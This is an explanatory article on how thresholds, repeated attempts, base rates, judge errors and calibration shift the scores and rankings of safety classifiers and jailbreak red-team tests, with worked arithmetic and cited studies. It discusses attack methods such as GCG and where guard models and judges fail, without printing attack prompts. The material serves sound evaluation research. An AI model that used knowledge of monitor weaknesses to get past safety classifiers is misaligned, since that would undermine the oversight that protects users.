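# How configuration choices affect safety classifier and red-team results

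## Safety classifiers, red-team tests and the choices behind their scores

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail model, is a model that labels a prompt or response as harmful or safe. Developers usually run it alongside a chatbot or another system built on a large language model. A red-team evaluation is a test in which people or programs try to make an AI system do something it should refuse to do. Researchers rank safety classifiers by how well they detect harmful content, and they rank AI systems and attacks by how often the attacks succeed.

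Safety rankings depend on the testers' choices as well as on the systems. Testers decide what confidence level a classifier must reach before it flags a message, how many tries an attacker gets, and who or what judges whether an attack worked. These and the other choices that turn a system and a test set into a score make up the configuration. Two teams can test the same two systems under different but reasonable configurations and publish different scores. Readers of a published comparison therefore need to know whether the gap between the systems would remain under another team's configuration.

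### Where classifiers work

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes safety classifiers as a long-standing primary layer of defence for large language models, used on both user inputs and model outputs. Some deployed systems check the two together. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier that evaluates each response alongside its prompt. Over one month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, also covers the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

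Researchers also use classifiers in red-team tests. A large test produces thousands of responses, too many for experts to read, so researchers often use a classifier or a general-purpose language model as the judge, which decides whether a response is harmful or an attack succeeded. When the judge is a classifier, its mistakes affect the score of the system being tested.

### One reply through a classifier

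*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a Meta paper whose design later guard models still follow, includes an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot tells them to steal one from the zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it encourages a crime. A tester therefore has to decide first which text to classify.

The text then goes into a template. Llama Guard's template states the task (checking the user's messages or the chatbot's), lists the categories of unsafe content with notes on what each one covers, gives the conversation, and specifies the answer format. The list of categories is the policy. To train the model to follow it, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted every category that an example violated and changed the example's label to safe. Older classifiers are not given a policy and, as OpenAI explains, have to infer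 the rule from thousands of labelled examples. Training therefore fixes their policy, whereas a tester using Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard supplies the policy at run time and can word it in more than one way.

Next comes a score. Llama Guard's answer begins with a single token (a word or piece of a word), either "safe" or "unsafe", and the model's raw scores for those two tokens yield a probability. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write it as

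$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

where each $z$ is the raw score of one token. Suppose the tiger answer gets 1.2 for "unsafe" and 0.8 for "safe". Its unsafe probability is then about 0.60. Even this step has variants: *TWGuard* (2026) takes the first token's probability over the model's whole vocabulary, which gives a slightly different number whenever some probability falls on other words. Tools that score each category separately need a rule for combining the scores, and Inan and colleagues take the highest.

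Guards that score a response token by token also need a rule for when to flag it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that a single cut-off is triggered by isolated high scores, while a rule that requires a long run of high scores cannot catch a harmful answer three tokens long. Most test sets contain few answers that short, so missing them barely changes the overall score.

The threshold is the score at or above which the classifier counts an item as harmful. Wang and Li offer example settings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With no change to the model, the tiger answer, which scores 0.60, counts as harmful at 0.3 and 0.5 but safe at 0.7.

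Researchers pick thresholds on quite different grounds:

- *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses 0.5 for every model and data set, partly because the real mix of harmful and safe traffic, which a tester would need for tuning, is often unknown.
- *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) uses 0.43 in its experiments, chosen on development data to balance missed harm against false alarms, and keeps 0.35 for deployments that want to catch more.
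- *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives each classifier two thresholds from the same 100 harmful and 100 non-harmful texts. One has the best overall balance. The other sits at the lowest score of any known harmful text, so that the classifier misses none of them.
- Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work backwards from cost to users and set thresholds so that the system refuses 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

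All of these choices are defensible, but they would put the same classifier at different points on the trade-off between catching harm and bothering harmless users.

### From labels to a metric

A tester scores a classifier's labels by comparing them with reference labels, usually assigned by people. In a hypothetical test of 100 prompts, 20 are harmful and 80 are safe, and the classifier flags 24 of the 100.

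| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe items that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 16 of 24, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either one is low. In this example it is 73%.

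The base rate is the share of items that are harmful, 20% in this set. On 1,000 prompts of which only 10 are harmful, the same classifier, with the same TPR and FPR, would catch 8 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 99 safe ones. Precision would drop to about 7% and F1 to about 14%. An F1 score therefore depends on the test set as well as the classifier.

Some papers add a metric that avoids the choice of threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) uses as its main metric, summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. It measures how well the classifier ranks harmful items above safe ones, but anyone who deploys the classifier still has to pick a threshold. AUPRC also still depends on the template, the policy and the reference labels, which can involve a lot of judgement. For example, *SEA-SafeguardBench* has a middle category,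 "sensitive", and counts sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive responses as harmful.

### One request through a red-team test

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out a pipeline that many later tests resemble. An attack method turns a harmful request into test prompts, the target model answers them, and a classifier decides which answers exhibit the harmful behaviour. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that do:

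$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ test prompts, $f_T(x_i)$ is the target's answer cut off at $T$ tokens, $y$ is the harmful behaviour, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The prompts in red-team test sets vary in quality. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found ordinary questions among them, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts on political activities, yet a model that answers the other nine still looks unsafe in the results.

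The attack then rewrites the phishing request. The tester chooses the attack and limits how much computation it can use. The target model's settings include the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the chat template that marks who is speaking, the randomness of the output, and the numerical precision at which the model runs. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran one automated attack, GCG, on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied settings like these and the filter on the attack's tokens. The ASR, counted over many attempts per request, ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the response length $T$ at 512 because this setting alone could change ASR by up to 30% under the text-matching judges of earlier work.

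The judge then decides whether the response counts as a successful attack. Early studies counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal phrase. Other studies borrowed classifiers built for toxic content, which measure something slightly different. As Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, a response can be full of abuse without addressing the request, or fulfil it completely in neutral, polite language. Newer judges are often language models with a written rubric, and some return a score between 0 and 1 that needs its own threshold. Where human annotators had marked responses as partly successful, Mu counted them as successes.

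Other rules are stricter. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) confirms a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different developer, agree. Cunningham and colleagues count a response as harmful if it meets at least half as many rubric criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. A judge has a TPR and an FPR like any other classifier, and each false positive counts a failed attack as a success.

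The last step is counting the successes. Suppose a tester sends 50 harmful requests, takes one response to each, and the judge marks 12 as successful. The one-attempt attack success rate (ASR) is 24%. If the tester takes three responses per request and 20 requests have at least one success, the any-of-3 ASR is 40%. With K responses per request, the measure is called any-of-K ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues note that "attack success rate" is a misleading name for such figures, since they give the share of requests that succeeded, not the share of attacks.

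### Scores, gaps and rankings

A score that moves with the configuration does not by itself undermine a comparison. Here are four invented F1 scores.

| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 82 | 61 |
| System B | 76 | 55 |

Each system has a swing of 21 points, which is the difference between its highest and lowest scores across the configurations tried. How good A appears therefore depends heavily on the set-up, but A beats B by 6 points in both columns.

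If B's bottom right score were 60 instead of 55, the gap would shrink to 1 point. If it were 66, B would lead by 5. The second case is a ranking reversal, meaning that a change in configuration changes which of two systems scores better. Even a small swing can cause one: when two systems start 1 point apart, a 2-point move by one of them is enough. Experiments on a single system, like the GCG runs of Beyer and colleagues, measure swing but not how the gap between systems changes.

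Published results show that a scoring choice can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the Qwen Team, gives three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Most benchmarks have only two, so the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) scores the model in a strict mode, where controversial counts as unsafe, and a loose mode, where it counts as safe. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest version gets an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. An older classifier, WildGuard-7B, gets 70.8, so Qwen3Guard scores below it in strict mode and above it in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, where WildGuard gets 89.4, Qwen3Guard scores higher in strict mode (91.4) and lower in loose mode (76.0).

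The report gives this Qwen3Guard model an average score of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks, using the better mode on each benchmark, as a footnote to the table discloses. Using one mode throughout gives an average of about 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose). Both are below the 87.0 of another competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, so Qwen3Guard's first place in that table depends on switching modes between benchmarks.

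### Same question or another one

The Qwen Team has an argument for switching modes: benchmarks define harm differently, and a user who knows which definition applies can pick the matching mode. On this view, the two modes apply different definitions of harm, so a difference between their results doesn't mean the measurement is unreliable.

A configuration choice is one of several defensible ways to measure the same thing. Changing the threat, the population of prompts, or the definition of harm changes what is being measured. Chouldechova and colleagues make this distinction precise by treating an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. To specify that probability, a tester has to state what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, and under what conditions the attacker works. Two ASRs are comparable only if their underlying probabilities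 are worth comparing.

In one published comparison, an attack called Generation Exploitation had an attack success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for another attack, GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses per request and sent the most promising one to the judge, while GCG sampled only one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

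The line between changing a configuration and changing the question is harder to draw for judges. Replacing one judge with another meant to detect the same thing is a configuration choice, but moving from "the model complied" to "the model gave usable harmful detail" changes the question. Few studies define success, as Chouldechova and colleagues complain, and Mu finds that popular judges have different definitions built in. So when a new judge reverses a ranking, it can be impossible to tell whether the old judge was inaccurate or was measuring something else. Changing the number of attempts is similarly ambiguous. If a report claims that one model resists an attacker with a single try better than another does, results that count success in any of 100 tries are irrelevant. If it claims only that the model is "safer", both single-try and 100-try results are relevant, provided that each model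 gets the same number of tries.

Sampling error is the variation that would remain if a tester kept every choice fixed and drew new prompts from the same source. Beyer and colleagues give a typical test in which 75 successes on 150 prompts produce an ASR of 50%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. Using ten times as many prompts would cut that interval to roughly a third of its width. It would not reduce the uncertainty from setting a threshold at 0.5 when 0.3 would have been as reasonable, because an interval computed under one configuration doesn't show what the ASR would be under another.

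## How thresholds, repeated attempts and judging errors can change a gap

Some effects of configuration follow from arithmetic alone. Given a classifier's true and false positive rates, or an attack's chance of success on one try, a reader can calculate how a score will move when the tester changes the threshold, the mix of test items, the number of attempts or the judge.

### Two classifiers at the same threshold

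Suppose a tester runs two classifiers, A and B, on 100 harmful and 100 safe items, first at a threshold of 0.5 and then at 0.1.

| Threshold | Classifier | Harmful items flagged | Safe items flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 60 | 5 | 0.727 |
| 0.5 | B | 80 | 20 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | A | 90 | 10 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | B | 84 | 30 | 0.785 |

At a threshold of 0.5, A has 60 true positives, 5 false alarms and 40 misses, so its F1 is (2 × 60) / (2 × 60 + 5 + 40), or 0.727. B leads by about 7 points at this threshold, but A leads by more than 11 points at 0.1.

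Using a threshold of 0.5 for both classifiers can make the comparison unfair, because 0.5 falls at a different point on each one's scale. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would make A flag 30 more harmful items and only 5 more safe ones. B would flag 4 more harmful items and 10 more safe ones, so for B the change would mostly add false alarms.

At 0.1, A catches more harmful items than B at either threshold, with fewer false alarms. B's lead at 0.5 therefore comes from a threshold poorly suited to A. If a tester set each classifier's threshold separately, for example to flag at most 10% of safe items, A would catch 90 harmful items and B no more than 80.

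A different base rate can also reverse the order. Suppose the tester keeps the 100 harmful items but uses 1,900 safe ones, and both classifiers keep the same error rates. At 0.5, A now raises 95 false alarms and B raises 380. A's F1 is 0.471 and B's is 0.286, so A leads at the threshold where it used to trail. With $r$ safe items for every harmful one,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{1 + \mathrm{TPR} + r\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

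As $r$ grows, the false positive rate counts for more. At a threshold of 0.5, the two classifiers tie when $r$ is 2.5, which is a base rate of about 29%. B does better when the share of harmful items is higher than that, and A does better when it is lower. At a threshold of 0.1, A has the lower rate for both kinds of error, so it does better at any base rate.

### Crossing curves

Testers can avoid picking a threshold by plotting results for all of them. A precision-recall curve shows the precision a classifier achieves at each level of recall. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR. If one classifier's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, the first raises fewer false alarms at every level of recall, so its precision is higher at any base rate.

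Two precision-recall curves can often cross, so that neither classifier has higher precision at every level of recall. For example, two more hypothetical classifiers, C and D, are run on the original 200 items. To catch 50 harmful items, C wrongly flags 1 safe item and D wrongly flags 10, so their precision is 98% and 83%. To catch 90, C wrongly flags 60 safe items and D only 20, so their precision is 60% and 82%. The curves cross somewhere between these two levels of recall. C suits an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms, while D suits one who has to catch nearly everything.

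A threshold-free metric such as AUPRC avoids the problem with comparing A and B, because halving all of A's scores would not change it. It isn't enough to choose between C and D, because it averages over levels of recall that one operator or the other would never use. Precision also varies with the base rate, so AUPRC values from test sets with different base rates are not comparable. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, but it also averages over thresholds that an operator would never use.

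### Any success in K attempts

In red-team tests, the number of attempts can have a larger effect than any threshold. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt on a request succeeds. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $K$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

The table applies this to two attacks, one with a 1% chance per attempt and one with a 2% chance.

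| Attempts per request | ASR at p = 1% | ASR at p = 2% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 90 | 59.5% | 83.8% | 24.2 |
| 392 | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9 |

The gap between the two attacks goes from 1 point to 24 and back to 2 across the rows, even though neither attack gets any better. The stronger attack stays ahead as long as both get the same number of attempts. With unequal numbers, the order can easily flip. For example, the weaker attack scores 59.5% with 90 attempts, while the stronger one scores 2% with a single attempt. The published comparison had this problem because it compared 392 responses with one.

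The formula holds only if every attempt on a request has the same chance of success and no attempt affects another. Fresh random responses to an unchanged prompt roughly meet these conditions. A model that always picks its most likely next token gives the same answer every time, so 90 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. Many attacks also revise their prompts in response to earlier refusals, which changes $p$ from one attempt to the next. Beyer and colleagues point out that, in real use, a provider could notice a long run of near-identical prompts and filter them out.

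Success chances also differ from request to request, and putting the average chance into the formula then overstates the result. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with shape parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $K$ they derive

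$$\mathrm{ASR}_K \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. In one of their simulations $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 4, which makes the average chance per attempt about 9%. A single $p$ of 9% would predict an ASR above 99.9% after 100 attempts. The Beta model gives about 74%, because many requests have a chance close to zero and hold out for a long time.

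This variation means that two attacks can swap ranks as attempts increase, even when both get the same number. For example, a narrow attack might always work on 20 of 100 requests and never on the rest, while a broad attack has a 5% chance on every request. The narrow attack leads by 20% to 5% after one attempt but trails by 20% to about 23% after five. Feng and colleagues found a real case against GPT-4.1-mini, where an attack that randomly changes the text of a request had a lower one-attempt ASR than an attack called ADV-LLM but a higher ASR after 15 attempts. In their model, the attack with the larger $\alpha$ always has the higher ASR after enough attempts, whichever attack led after one.

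Judging mistakes accumulate in the same way as successes. If the judge wrongly counts a failed response as a success with probability $f$, and its mistakes are independent, then $K$ failed responses produce at least one false success with probability

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an $f$ of 1% and 50 responses per request. The attack would score 39.5% even if none of the responses were harmful. With 90 and 392 responses, it would score 59.5% and 98.1%, the same as the 1% attack in the table. A reader who sees only the ASR cannot tell an attack that works 1% of the time from a useless attack scored by a judge that errs 1% of the time.

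The judge's errors are probably not independent either, because a judge that misclassifies one style of answer is likely to misclassify similar answers to the same request. Its errors would then cluster on a few requests, and the total would grow more slowly than the formula predicts. The bias would still favour attacks that generate many responses. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers testing such attacks to account for the judge's false positive rate and, where possible, check the successes by hand.

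### A judge that errs differently on two systems

Judging errors can also distort a one-attempt comparison. Let $a$ be the true success rate. The judge correctly counts a share TPR of the true successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures, so

$$\text{expected ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\times a + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues consider a case where attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The counts below match their figures, for 100 responses from each system.

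| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True successes that the judge counts | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct judgments | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but most are missed successes on X and false successes on Y. This difference is enough to create a 14-point gap between two equally vulnerable systems, and readers couldn't detect it from the judge's overall accuracy alone. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that a judge with a fixed ROC curve (area under the curve 0.91) can produce a wide range of expected ASRs from the same true rate, depending on its threshold.

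If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both systems, the damage is limited. Subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

$$\text{expected gap} = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\times(a_1-a_2)$$

Any judge that does better than chance then shrinks the gap but preserves the order. With the rates from System X, 0.76 and 0.16, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6 points.

If a judge's error rates differ between models, they can reverse the models' ranking, most easily when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose attacks truly succeed against one model 10% of the time and against a safer model 5% of the time. The judge recognises 90% of true successes on both, but it counts 2% of failures as successes on the first model and 10% on the safer one. The expected measured ASRs are then 10.8% and 14.0%, so the safer model looks worse. Because nearly all the responses in this test are failures, a modest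 difference in how often the judge counts them as successes outweighs the real difference between the models.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case outside safety testing in which a language model acting as judge reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B when graded against the answer key. When graded by the judge, it scored 12.7 points lower, with a 95% interval from 17.3 to 7.9 points lower. The judge's TPR minus FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is little better than guessing. A judge can most easily get a comparison wrong when the models' true accuracies are close. On mathematics questions, the judge did better on both models, but their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, and it still scored Gemma 4.6 points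 lower, with an interval that excluded zero.

Researchers who know the judge's error rates can undo the distortion by solving the formula for $a$:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for X and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for Y. The correction comes from medical screening, where it is named after Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The error rates have to be estimated from responses that people have also labelled, and the confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. In one of their examples, with a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3 and a raw score of 30%, getting the interval's width below 10 points takes about 200 labelled responses, even with an unlimited test set.

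Labelling responses from every system is expensive, and estimating the judge's error rates once for all of them reduces that expense. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labelled sample has a different mix from the test set, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. In Fiedler's biology case, the error rates differed between the two models. Correcting both with one shared pair of rates put Gemma 33 points behind, much further from the truth than the raw score. Giving each model its own rates removed this confident error but left an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. With a judge this weak, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies every uncertainty in the numerator, so it cannot correct the scores reliably. Fiedler advises publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making a weaker claim when they are poor or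 far apart.

### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful ASR comparison: the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must measure its probability accurately (measurement validity). Comparing any-of-392 ASR with one-attempt ASR fails the first condition even if the judge makes no errors. Comparing systems X and Y meets the first condition, because the tester wants to estimate the same kind of probability for both, but fails the second because the judge's errors make the measurements inaccurate.

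The tester used one judge for X and Y and one threshold for A and B, but running an identical procedure on both systems doesn't guarantee either condition. An identical procedure isn't always necessary either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need a common definition but separate tests.

The wording of a claim matters for classifiers as it does for attacks. B's lead in the first table shows that it has a higher F1 at a threshold of 0.5 on balanced data, but not that it is better at telling harmful content from safe content.

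### Sampling error and paired comparison

A comparison that meets both conditions is still subject to chance. For a single system tested on 150 prompts, Beyer and colleagues give an interval of about 8 points either side of 50%. They expect the real uncertainty to be larger because responses vary from run to run and future prompts will differ from the tested ones. A gap between two systems contains the sampling error of both. If each system were tested on a separate set of 150 prompts and scored near 50%, the gap would have to exceed about 11 points before a standard 95% interval excluded zero.

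Testing both systems on the same prompts usually measures the gap between them more precisely, provided that the analysis compares their results prompt by prompt. Some requests are harder than others for almost any model to refuse, so part of the variation is common to both systems and cancels out of the difference. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 requests against one model and on 60 of the same 150 against another, the gap is 10 percentage points.

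| | Second model fails | Second model holds |
|---|---|---|
| First model fails | 55 | 20 |
| First model holds | 5 | 70 |

The gap is 10 points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 21 points, so there may be no real difference. The paired analysis relies on the 25 requests where the models differ, 20 one way and 5 the other, and gives an interval from about 4 to 16 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this gain in precision "free" because both analyses use the same data.

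Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance variation. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he calculates that two models scoring near 50% need a gap of 11 points to pass the usual significance test if the analyst ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points. Also averaging over many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4, because averaging removes most of the prediction noise. In a red-team test, averaging ten responses per request gives a more precise one-attempt ASR, while counting a success in any of the ten estimates the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

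Leaderboards also raise the risk of finding a false gap, because they compare many systems at once. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" gap at the 5% level would be $1-0.95^{15}$, or about 54%. The tests share models and so are not independent, but the risk is still well above 5%. Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* and concludes that an analyst has to account for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons before claiming a ranking.

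More prompts and better pairing would not have corrected Fiedler's biology comparison, only given it a narrower interval around the wrong answer.

### How often reversals happen

Arithmetic gives the conditions for a reversal, but finding out how many published comparisons meet them takes data on real systems. A and B change places because 30 of A's harmful items score between 0.1 and 0.5. If real classifiers' scores are distributed in similar ways, using a common threshold would rarely change the order. A judge's errors matter little if they are nearly equal across the systems people compare, and the number of attempts matters little if different attacks succeed easily on the same requests. The data on thresholds are easy to collect, because a researcher who has saved a classifier's scores can apply any threshold to them without running the classifier again.

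## Re-scoring saved classifier outputs

Besides the threshold, a researcher with saved scores can change the metric, the averaging method or the rule for ambiguous labels. Any difference in the result then comes from that choice alone.

### Classifiers with and without an adjustable score

If a guard model always writes the likelier of "safe" and "unsafe", a tester who reads only that word is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. *TWGuard* therefore describes guard models built on language models as having a fixed threshold, which a tester can vary only by calculating a score from the token probabilities.

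Commercial services often don't return explicit scores. *Poly-Guard* (2025) does not report AUPRC because services such as Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail don't provide them. *SEA-SafeguardBench* instead converts the services' severity levels into numbers, so that Google Model Armor's levels 0 to 3 become 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1. The spacing is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect AUPRC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The small number of levels is a bigger limitation, because a service with four levels has only three useful thresholds and its operator can't choose a point between them.

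Sources disagree about whether Qwen3Guard's threshold can be tuned using token probabilities. Wang and Li claim it can't, because the model writes its verdict as text ("Safety: Safe"). *SalamahBench* (2026) extracts the label from that text by pattern matching, which discards the probabilities. But the model's weights are public, so a tester can read the probabilities at the point where the verdict appears. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) scores Qwen3Guard this way, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* reports an AUPRC for it. The limitation seems to come from how testers usually extract the verdict.

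### Three models across the threshold range

*SEA-SafeguardBench* contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It has three parts:

- The general part has 600 prompt-response pairs per language. They come from three English safety benchmarks, and annotators corrected the machine translations.
- For the in-the-wild part, native speakers wrote safe and harmful prompts about the same local subjects, such as festivals or landmarks.
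- The content-generation part has requests to promote or explain things that people should not do in a given country, with responses from GPT-4o. Four annotators labelled each pair. Items without a clear majority went into the "sensitive" category, along with those that most annotators considered sensitive.

The benchmark's developers varied the threshold for three models. For two guard models, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so scoring them at the usual 0.5 understated their performance. F1 hardly changed for the third, Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose Google model instructed to act as a classifier.

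The developers plot these results as curves without tabulating the values, and they don't say whether any model overtakes another. The reported numbers are therefore not enough to determine whether the order reverses, although a reversal seems likely. In the fixed-threshold results for English prompts in the general part, Llama Guard has an F1 of 84.1 and Gemma 84.6. If Gemma's score stays about the same, Llama Guard will move ahead if a lower threshold raises its score by more than half a point.

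The two classifiers have similar F1 scores but behave very differently. The published F1 and false positive rates imply that Llama Guard flagged about 275 of the 349 harmful prompts and 30 of the 251 safe ones, while Gemma flagged about 337 of the harmful prompts and 111 of the safe ones. If 10% of the prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, F1 would be about 55 for Llama Guard and 32 for Gemma.

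The benchmark's high base rate also favours low thresholds. Flagging all 600 of these prompts would give an F1 of 73.6, higher than six of the 22 systems in the results, including ShieldGemma 9B (68.6). In mostly safe traffic, a low threshold would produce many more false alarms for each harmful prompt caught, so the peak near 0.1 is not a recommendation for deployment.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often items are harmful. For example, 80% of the items that score 0.8 should be harmful.

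A calibrated classifier's F1 should peak at a threshold equal to half its best F1. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of harmful items plus the number of flagged items. Flagging one more item, with probability $q$ of being harmful, adds $2q$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if $q$ is more than half the current F1. With a best F1 of 84%, the peak should therefore be at a threshold of about 0.42. If a classifier with that F1 peaks near 0.1 instead, items that score around 0.1 must be harmful about 42% of the time, so those scores are far too low on that test set.

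The usual summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the classifier's labels into $M$ groups by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is one group and $N$ is the total number of items. Suppose half of a model's labels have 95% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 70% confidence and are right 65% of the time. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 10%.

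In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured expected calibration error (ECE) for nine guard models on public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Both exceed 10%, which the researchers say is typically considered poor. Most of the models were overconfident, making most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

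The errors also varied widely between data sets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The original Llama Guard's ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%. A high F1 didn't guarantee good calibration. On prompts that included jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could be better calibrated, though the three models whose scores *SEA-SafeguardBench* examined often scored ambiguous items as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

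The ECE that Liu and colleagues use measures confidence in the chosen label, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe". This can hide errors in the harm scores themselves. Suppose 100 texts score 0.1 and another 100 score 0.9. If 20 texts in the first group and all 100 in the second are harmful, 90% of the labels are correct. That matches the average confidence, so the ECE is zero even though both scores understate the probability of harm.

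One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With a constant of 2, a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.25 and a probability of 0.5 stays the same. The correction keeps the items in the same order, so AUPRC doesn't change. The labels at a threshold of 0.5 also stay the same, because no probability crosses 0.5, but a threshold of 0.1 or 0.3 would flag different items.

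Liu and colleagues fitted the constant on one small benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to the others. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, while MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A correction fitted on one data set may therefore improve calibration only slightly on another, or worsen it.

### One threshold for all models or one for each

Using a shared threshold shows how the models would compare if an operator installed them and left the threshold alone, though it may suit one model better than another. To compare the models with tuned thresholds, a tester can choose each model's threshold on separate data to meet a common target.

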